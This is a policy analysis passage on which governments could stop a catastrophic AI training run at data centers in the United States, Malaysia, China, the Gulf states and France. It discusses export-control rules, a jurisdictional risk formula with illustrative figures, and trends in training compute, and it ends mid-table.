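The rule also gives the United States influence over host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or blacklisting (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Malaysia now has a commercial reason to learn what its data centers are doing, which could improve its own supervision.

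Finally, the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into tiers and required licenses almost everywhere. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also emphasised security and trust standards for AI abroad. Companies with a special authorization to build data centers would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Those requirements were the more relevant part for weakest-link risk, because they could have made it harder to steal a model from a foreign site.

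### What the rule leaves out, and objections to it

The law firms' detailed summaries describe no terms about the safety of the run itself, such as safety tests before or during training, monitoring of the model, a duty to report incidents or a procedure for shutting a run down. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An American developer could train a model in Malaysia without any safety tests and comply fully, while a Chinese developer with excellent supervision would need a license. BIS could add safety conditions when it reviews applications case by case, but it has not announced any.

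Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data center owners to reserve the contractual right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. This gives an operator a legal way to cut off a customer quickly. The clauses are meant to keep operators from breaking export law, but they might also help a government stop a dangerous run.

Critics doubt that BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. It had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale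 argues that this leaves BIS's authority for parts of the rule unclear. If a court found that BIS lacked that authority, the United States would lose some of its control over chips after delivery.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction is old, because the 2023 rule has always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and sites where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and many operators had thought their rentals were legal. Operators that fear punishment for past rentals might share less information with officials, which would make the customer checks less useful.

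BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale took the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule, which makes strict enforcement less certain. Many in Congress think American controls are too weak, and senators have proposed tracking chips and letting Congress review licenses.

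### The developer's nationality

The developer's home state can also claim jurisdiction under the nationality principle, and it keeps that authority when the developer moves a run to another site. Engineers can stop a run within minutes, wherever they work, so an order to the company could be the fastest way to stop it. But a government that depends on the developer for information can't act until the developer notices and reports a problem. OpenAI, for example, took nearly eight weeks to document the Medicare breach.

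The repealed Diffusion Rule shows what a law on this ground might look like. It would have required a license to export the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The license requirement would have restricted where a developer could send a finished model, but not whether it could train one. The new rule removed this control along with the country tiers.

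Companies can weaken a government's nationality-based authority over them by changing their nationality. BIS checks a customer's ultimate parent, which should stop a Chinese developer from avoiding the rule through a foreign subsidiary. A developer that moved both its headquarters and its owners abroad would be harder to reach. Home states also have the strongest motive not to stop a run, since they expect to gain the most from a successful model.

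The four grounds give very different results from site to site. The table counts governments rather than grounds, because the United States has two grounds at Johor but would make one decision.

| Site | Territory | Operator | Chip license | Developer | Governments able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | United States | United States | Does not apply | United States (Anthropic) | 1 |
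| Oracle cluster, Johor | Malaysia | United States | United States | China (ByteDance) | 3 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Indonesia | United States | United States | Unknown | At least 2 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | China | China | None abroad | Probably China | 1 |

The sites with the fewest outside checks are in the United States and China, the two countries that train the most advanced models. Only one government can stop a run in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, while three may be able to stop a run in Johor.

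### The chance that every government fails

The risk formula from earlier can take account of this. Let dⱼ be the chance in a given year that someone at site j attempts a run that would cause a global catastrophe unless a government stopped it. Let fⱼ₁, fⱼ₂ and so on be the chances that each government able to stop the run fails to do so. If those failures are independent, the site's risk is

pⱼ = dⱼ × fⱼ₁ × fⱼ₂ × … × fⱼₘ

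where m is the number of governments. The combined risk of all the sites is still P = 1 − Π(1 − pⱼ).

Each f reflects both a government's ability to stop a dangerous run and its willingness to do so. Suppose a government would know of the danger and have the legal and practical means to act in 75% of cases, and would act in 80% of those. It would then stop 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of dangerous runs, and f would be 40%. New laws and inspectors raise the first percentage but may not raise the second.

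In the Megaspeed case, the US government could have restricted Nvidia's exports to the company earlier, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to do so. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the government had the power to act but put its relations with China first. An analyst who looked only at the law would have set f too low.

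In an example with invented figures, two sites each have a 10% chance per year of a dangerous attempt. At the first, which resembles Johor, the host state fails to stop an attempt 60% of the time, and the operator's and developer's home states each fail 40% of the time. At the second, a single government is responsible and fails only 20% of the time.

| | Site with three governments | Site with one government |
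|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous attempt (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that every government fails | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6% | 20% |
| Risk of the site (p) | 0.96% | 2% |

Together, the two sites have a risk of 1 − (0.9904 × 0.98), or about 2.9% a year. Three fairly unreliable governments protect better than one good one if their failures are independent.

They may well not be. Suppose that in 20% of cases the developer hides the danger so well that no government learns of it. Each government can have the same overall failure rate as before if the host fails in half of the remaining cases and the other two in a quarter of them. The chance that all three fail is then

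0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 22.5%

The site's risk rises from 0.96% to 2.25%, which is slightly higher than the risk at the site with one government. The combined risk of the two sites rises to about 4.2%. Adding a fourth government would hardly help, because it would miss the same 20% of cases as the other three.

Governments might also fail together for reasons other than concealment. They may rely on the same company's reports, or each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. A trade truce can make Washington and Beijing both reluctant to act. American officials may need the host's police, as they did in Singapore, so a host's refusal to cooperate can cause both governments to fail. But a warning from one government can also prompt the others to act.

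The American rule on remote access could change which governments can stop a run. If it makes ByteDance move its training from Johor to Inner Mongolia, Malaysia and the United States will lose their authority over those runs, and only Beijing will be able to stop them. The rule might still reduce the risk, because Chinese developers with fewer chips would do fewer or smaller runs. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the rented chips Huawei can replace and how often Beijing would stop a dangerous run at home.

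## Judging whether a new host adds a link: the Gulf states

If ByteDance moved its training from Johor to Inner Mongolia, two of the three governments able to stop the runs would lose that power. But if an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, the UAE could stop the run as well as the United States. The number of host countries would rise by one, yet the run might be safer. The Gulf states are building some of the largest AI sites outside the United States, so an analyst has to decide whether each site adds a link or only relocates training that an existing host government could still stop.

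### The test

A new host adds risk if it hosts dangerous runs that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or if it takes over runs from another country and supervises them less well. Moving runs to a host with equally good supervision adds no risk.

The risk formula gives this test a rough numerical form. Let E be the chance per year of a dangerous attempt among the extra runs, and M the same chance among the runs that moved. Let qₙ be the chance that every government able to stop a run at the new host fails to do so, and qₒ the same chance at the old host. When the risks are small, the global risk P changes by about

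ΔP ≈ E × qₙ + M × (qₙ − qₒ)

Training runs that would not otherwise have happened can only raise the risk. Runs that move from another country raise it if the new host supervises them worse than the old one did, and lower it if the new host supervises them better.

It is hard to tell whether a training run in the Gulf is extra or has moved from another site, because developers do not announce where they would otherwise have trained. While the memory shortage lasts, a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is usually one that another site does without, which suggests that most Gulf runs in the next year or so would be moved ones. A run could still be extra if American power companies cannot connect new sites quickly, because chips that would have sat in a warehouse could be used sooner in the Gulf. It could also be extra if a Gulf buyer outbids a company that wanted the chips for video recommendations,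 then uses them for training.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 would build it on 10 square miles and operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

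Only the first phase, Stargate UAE, is under construction. G42 is building the 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the first 200 megawatts were on schedule for 2026, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that part as nearly finished.

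The first 200 megawatts would be enough to make the Emirates a host at the 2025 frontier. Epoch AI projects 2,021,000 H100e for the site's full gigawatt, so 200 megawatts would run about 400,000 if that capacity is spread evenly. At the less efficient ratio of the Malaysian site at Nusajaya, about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, 200 megawatts would run 250,000. Either number is more than the 170,000 needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but well short of the 870,000 estimated for the largest runs of late 2026.

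The official descriptions suggest that the campus is meant for inference. The Commerce Department presented it as a base from which American cloud companies could serve people within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Neither description rules out training, and a single cluster of this size could do it. An analyst should therefore count the site as a possible training host and treat its stated purpose as a reason to expect fewer training runs there.

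### The March 2026 strikes and the revised plan

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahraini site because it helped supply intelligence to the American military, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its Emirati zones.

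Stargate UAE may be a target too. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The war has changed the plan for the rest of the campus. Four people told Reuters in September that the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defences with drone and missile interceptors. Facilities for the most sensitive data, including military data, might go inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

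If the campus were spread out, a single training run could not use all 5 gigawatts unless very fast connections joined the sites. The Emirates could still host frontier training, because a separate 500-megawatt site would hold about a million H100e at Stargate UAE's ratio of compute to power, which is more than the largest runs of late 2026 probably need. Supervision could become harder, because inspectors would have more places to visit. Satellite images would also show less of an underground site, though its cooling equipment and power lines would probably still be visible.

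The strikes affect weakest-link risk mainly through how developers respond, because a missile that hits a data center ends a training run but does not make a model dangerous. A developer that expects an attack has a reason to keep copies of a half-trained model in other places, and each copy gives thieves another target. It also has a reason to train its most valuable models outside the Gulf, which would leave the region with inference and smaller runs.

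### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's effort runs through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) lists Humain's targets as 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Work has started on much less capacity than that.

Humain and DataVolt, a digital infrastructure company, have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt will own and operate the site. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2027. In October 2026, Humain was still seeking a contractor for another 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain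 tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Even if both sites opened on time, they would provide 200 megawatts, less than an eighth of the target for 2027.

The chip orders are also modest. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an agreement for up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. About 6,000 Blackwell chips, worth roughly 15,000 H100e, were due by the end of 2026, and about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. If the Rubin chips need about half a kilowatt per H100e, as at Stargate UAE, their 70 megawatts would add about 140,000 H100e. The whole order would then total about 155,000 H100e, slightly below the bar for the 2025 frontier even if Humain put all of it in one place. Humain has set aside 50 of the 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. If that customer is a model developer, its home state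 would be the United States.

Qatar has mostly announced funding rather than sites. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign fund, agreed to a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Epoch AI has not found a large working site in either Qatar or Saudi Arabia.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
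|---|---|---|---|
| Large site already working | None located | None located | None located |
| Under construction | Stargate UAE, 1 GW, with the first 200 MW nearly finished | Oxagon, first 100 MW | No large site identified |
| Announced | 5 GW in total, probably on several sites | Oxagon 1.5 GW, Riyadh 100 to 200 MW, more than 6 GW nationally by 2034 | $20 billion venture, partly abroad |
| Operator | G42 with American companies | DataVolt at Oxagon | Unclear |
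| Probable use | Mostly inference, training possible | Cloud rental, training possible | Unclear |

The Middle East had roughly 1 gigawatt of data centers of all kinds in 2026, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to the property firm JLL, as cited by EnterpriseAM. Only the Emirates are likely to host training at the 2025 frontier in the near term, though Saudi Arabia might follow in 2027 or 2028.

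### The July 2026 rule

The United States controls who in the Gulf may receive advanced chips, and in July 2026 it loosened that control for the Emirates. BIS's final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on July 10. It took the country off BIS's lists of chemical, biological and missile concerns and moved it to Country Group A:5, which contains close partners that qualify for the widest exemptions from export licenses. BIS cited the Emirates' military ties with the United States, their own export controls and their role in the war with Iran.

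Membership in Country Group A:5 would normally end the license requirement for advanced AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates but exempted a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the Emirates | License needed for advanced AI chips? | End of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None set |
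| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | – |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Yes, unless BIS approves them | – |

Anthropic is not on the list. Any company can ask to join it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. BIS attached no conditions about the safety of models trained on the chips.

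BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their exemption if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. It did not explain what that involves. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to create a separate American-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of its business or sell a majority stake to an American buyer. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

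The clause appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The regulation itself does not mention nationality, and it ends the exemption for both companies automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice. G42 would therefore need a decision from BIS to keep its exemption even if it became American.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep its status than restructure G42 for it. An American G42 would lose much of its appeal to governments that want computing power outside the reach of American law. Making the company American would also give Washington a lasting claim over the operator of Gulf sites. That claim would be much weaker if "becoming a U.S. company" meant only registering in Delaware, with the same owners and managers in Abu Dhabi.

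If the exemption ends, the chips already in Abu Dhabi will stay there, but G42 would need a license for new ones. Stargate UAE might also be affected, even though OpenAI and Oracle keep their own exemptions, because every end user of a license-free shipment has to be on the list. How much this would slow the site depends on whether BIS regards G42 as an end user there.

Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than the Emirates. In 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the Emirates' G42. That is about 87,500 H100e per company, enough to complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months if the company kept all its chips at one site. The Emirates have since gained a standing status, while Humain depends on a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or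 user.

### What has changed since July

Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule on remote access does not include the Emirati exemptions, but the rule still limits them. BIS said in July that its list of approved recipients does not override the license requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which restrict particular uses and users. In November it put the remote-access restriction in part 744. G42 can therefore import chips without a license, but it would need one to give a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power.

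On November 20 President Trump threatened to go much further, with a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He told reporters he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman 2026) reports that he mentioned a planned data center in Finland but gave no rate, date or list of companies. Such a tax could keep more runs in the United States. It could also encourage Gulf companies to build sites without American partners, which The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* presents as good news for the region. If Oracle and OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, the American government would lose one of its grounds for stopping runs there.

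### Domestic rules and foreign law

A host government can add protection only if it can stop a training run and would do so. By the end of 2025, none of the three Gulf states had a general law on AI training. The Emirates had a charter of AI principles, Saudi Arabia had ethics principles and guidelines from its data and AI authority, and Qatar had guidelines on secure use and rules for AI in its financial sector. All three also had personal data laws. These rules cover privacy, fairness and the use of finished systems, and would do little to help officials stop a dangerous run. The governments could probably still shut down a site by decree, since they have broad executive powers and control the power supply.

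Whether the Gulf states would stop a training run is harder to judge. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs the Abu Dhabi council responsible for AI policy. He is also the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he controls G42. In an emergency, one telephone call from him might be enough to stop a run at Stargate UAE. But he would be deciding as both regulator and owner, so the government and the operator should not count as two separate checks.

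Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some legal authority over data centers in the kingdom. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. The draft would allow a foreign government, by agreement with Saudi Arabia, to have a data center in the kingdom where the foreign government's law applied. A looser arrangement would let a cloud provider's customers choose a foreign country whose law would govern their data, and Saudi courts would help enforce that country's court orders.

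Estonia already keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive work that it cannot see.

Exempting a site from the host's law is harmless when the site only stores another state's archives, but at a training site it would take away the host's ability to stop a run. If American law replaced Saudi law in a hall where an American developer trained a model, Washington would be the only government with clear authority, just as it would be if the hall were in Tennessee. If the guest state had little interest in supervision, perhaps nobody would use that authority. For a foreign-law zone, an analyst should ask which government has agreed to act there,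 and count the host as a link only if it has kept a right to intervene.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a world with two existing hosts, the United States and China, and one new host in the Gulf.

| Input | United States | China | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous attempt per year | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the host government fails to stop it | 40% | 40% | 70% |
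| Chance that the US government, acting from abroad, fails to stop it | – | – | 40% |
| Resulting risk | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.56% |

The Gulf risk is 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.40, or 0.56%. Without the Gulf, the combined risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 4.0%. If Gulf runs are in addition to those elsewhere, it rises to 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.9944), or 4.5%. If the United States loses its ability to stop Gulf runs, for example because G42 trains its own models on chips it already has, only the Gulf government can stop them and the Gulf risk rises to 1.4%. If the runs instead moved from the United States, the chance of a dangerous attempt in the United States falls from 5% to 3%.

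| Case | US risk | China's risk | Gulf risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gulf host | 2.0% | 2.0% | – | 4.0% |
| Extra runs, both governments can stop them | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.56% | 4.5% |
| Extra runs, American reach lapses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Moved runs, American reach holds | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.7% |
| Moved runs, American reach lapses | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

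The same Gulf host, with the same site, chips and engineers, lowers the risk in one case and raises it by a third in another. The effect depends on where the training runs would otherwise have taken place and on how long the United States keeps its influence over the host.

The Gulf would more realistically host a mix of moved and extra runs than only one kind. On these inputs, about 70% of its runs would have to be moved ones for the combined risk to stay at 4.0%. The result also depends on how well the United States can act from a distance. If its chance of failing rose from 40% at home to 57% in the Gulf, moving runs there would not reduce the risk, because 0.57 × 0.70 is about 40%, the same as the American failure rate at home.

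The example generously assumes that the two governments fail independently. If Emirati officials learned of danger only when Washington told them, they would add no protection, and extra runs would raise the combined risk to 4.7%. A foreign-law zone that removed the host's authority would have the same effect.

### Whether Gulf sites extend American control or weaken security

Supporters argue that the Gulf projects keep the region inside the American system. In return for chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China, and G42 has broken with Huawei, according to June Park. The May 2025 agreement reserved the campus's computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers, with checks on customers. BIS has an export control officer in the country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the region as a deliberate part of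 "America's global compute footprint". In November the Emirates and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

Supporters also warn that a refusal would push the Gulf toward Chinese suppliers. President Trump used a similar argument against building abroad, saying that China would take the data centers. The warning is weaker for frontier training, because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's and Chinese developers want nearly all of it. A Gulf state that turned to Huawei could run many services but would struggle to host a frontier run for some years. That delay gives Washington time, and it could probably have asked for more in return for the chips.

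Critics worry that chips or know-how could be diverted to Chinese companies, and they also worry about conflicts of interest and the safety of the sites. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether such deals influenced chip approvals, and their party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

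Nobody has shown that the deals changed a decision. The concern for the risk formula is that a government with a financial interest in a foreign partner may hesitate to stop a training run there. The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, host American bases, and own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These ties could make an American president reluctant to order a shutdown in Abu Dhabi, but the president might be at least as reluctant to order one in Texas, where the same companies have even more money at stake.

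The July rule weakened one safeguard. Officials have the most influence when they review a license application, when they can ask who will use the chips and refuse delivery. Eight American companies, G42, Core42 and the Emirati government can now receive chips without a license, so officials lose that chance. BIS could still drop a company from the list, but it would first have to find a reason, and by then the company might have all the chips it needs. The April 2027 deadline partly restores the check for G42. The check would be stronger if BIS used the renewal to ask for security standards, notice of large training runs and a tested way to shut them down.

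Both sides have mainly argued about who gets the chips and whether China will benefit. Few have asked whether anybody would notice a dangerous run in Abu Dhabi, or who would stop it. The evidence so far favours treating the Emirates as a host but not yet as a separate link, as long as American developers do the training and American companies help run the site. That judgement should change if G42 or another local company starts its own frontier run, if American partners withdraw, or if Washington loses interest in enforcing its conditions. Saudi Arabia should stay on a watch list until one of its sites has more than 100,000 H100e in operation.

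### Comparison with France

France is another probable newcomer. In May 2025 the Emirati investor MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral and Nvidia announced a campus near Paris that they plan to expand to 1.4 gigawatts. Unlike the Gulf states, France brings a regulator as well as sites. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, impose fines and order a model off the market.

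These powers depend on where a model is sold, not where it is trained. They cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi if its developer sells it in Europe, but the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Officials would therefore have clearer authority over a finished model than over a training run under way at a site near Paris. Still, a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to prepare for European regulators' questions during training, and no Gulf regulator asks anything similar.

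The United States has less hold over France than over the Gulf states. BIS does not enforce its license requirement for advanced chips in France unless the buyer belongs to a company from China or another embargoed country, so Washington would have no obvious way to stop a run by Mistral, a French company. Suppose that French and European officials together failed 50% of the time, instead of the 70% assumed for the Gulf, and the other invented inputs stayed the same. Extra runs by an American developer in France would raise the combined risk from 4.0% to 4.3%. Extra runs by a French developer, which only the Europeans could stop, would raise it to 4.9%, even with a fairly good regulator. That is more than the 4.5% for Gulf runs that two weaker governments can stop, but less than the 5.3% for Gulf runs that Washington can no longer reach.

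## Estimating how long the count stays valid

Stargate UAE will probably pass the bar of 170,000 H100e when its first phase opens, but the largest training runs already need several times as many chips. Meanwhile, training a model as good as the best of 2025 takes less compute every year. An analyst therefore needs two counts. The number of countries able to train the largest model of the day may fall as runs grow, while the number able to train a model of some fixed capability may rise as that capability takes less compute. The frontier count is the right one if only the newest models are dangerous. If danger begins at a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, the fixed-capability count matters more, and it goes out of date faster.

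### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both things can happen at once. They divide the path from money to performance into two steps. Hardware price performance, f_h, sets how many operations a developer gets for an investment of i dollars. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, sets how well a model trained with that many operations performs on a direct measure, such as its error in predicting text. Performance p is then

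p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Cheaper training has an "access effect", because a given level of performance takes less money to reach, and a "performance effect", because a given budget buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual, but by then the large investor has moved on to something better. In practice, leaders have pulled further ahead than this example suggests, because they have raised their budgets faster than others and publish fewer of their methods.

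Once others can reproduce a dangerous capability, a lead helps only if the leader can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. A lead can also disappear if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly helps with that task. If a dangerous skill had a similar ceiling, everyone who reached it would eventually be equally good at it.

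### How fast the largest runs grow

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a lower factor of 4.1, which covers notable models of all kinds since 2010. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest run had grown by a factor of 5 a year from that date, it would have reached about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A run of that size needs 1.45 million H100e for 100 days. Only the United States has a located site that large, so the choice between the two factors doesn't change the count.

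Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, which together give a factor of about 5.2. Sites are growing more slowly. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, another American site, to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That is 2.5 times as much in 14 months, while training runs on a trend of 5 times a year would grow 6.5 times.

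The table shows how long each site would take to complete the largest training run of early 2028. One column assumes that runs keep growing fivefold each year, and the other assumes that they grow only as fast as the largest site does.

| Site | Expected capacity (H100e) | Runs grow 5 times a year | Runs grow with the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion, United States | 3,700,000 | 257 days | 98 days |
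| Stargate UAE | 2,021,000 | about 15 months | 180 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | over 4 years | over 20 months |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 388,000 | over 6 years | about 2.5 years |

If runs kept growing on trend, even the American site would need more than eight months for one, and no other country would be a practical host. If runs grew only as fast as the sites, the Emirates could join the United States as a host at the frontier, provided a developer accepted a run of about six months. The slower case seems more likely, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the runs. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories have grown by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and that their growth may slow once it depends on total chip production. The frontier count will therefore probably stay at one or two until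 2028, unless China has a much larger site than anyone has located.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls differ by a factor of 20. A common older figure is that it falls by a factor of about 3 each year. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that figure describes pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. It leaves out gains from later phases of training, which have since become important.

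*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold across families of models. It combines many test scores into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and measures how much the score rises with compute within a single family of models. It attributes any improvement that compute cannot explain to better methods or data. The method's weak point is that it estimates the link between score and compute from 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

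MIRI's estimate is more direct. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it takes the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls by a factor of about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a personal guess of about 10, with an interval of 2 to 50.

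Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The two lower figures are meant to capture how much the methods themselves have improved, and the main analysis behind the figure of 6 excludes models known to have learned from larger ones. MIRI measures how quickly followers catch up by any means, including copying. Recent models also do more of their reasoning when they answer a question, which moves part of the cost from training to inference and makes training look cheaper.

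Data problems also widen the range of estimates. Few developers publish their training compute, so one model that used an unusually large amount can skew a whole trend line. Critics of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed to xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute for its quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the same range about a week later with far less. Removing Grok 3 and one other disputed model lowered the average estimated rate of progress from about 57× to 44× a year, while the median stayed at 16×. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests.

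Followers in a new host state would use every shortcut available, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one for counting countries. If the compute needed falls r times a year, a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵, or one fiftieth, after t years:

t = ln(50) ÷ ln(r)

The table applies this to each rate. The last two columns start from 170,000 H100e, the amount such a run needs today if it lasts 100 days.

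| Yearly fall | Source | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP | H100e needed after one year | H100e needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older pre-training estimate | 3.6 | 57,000 | 19,000 |
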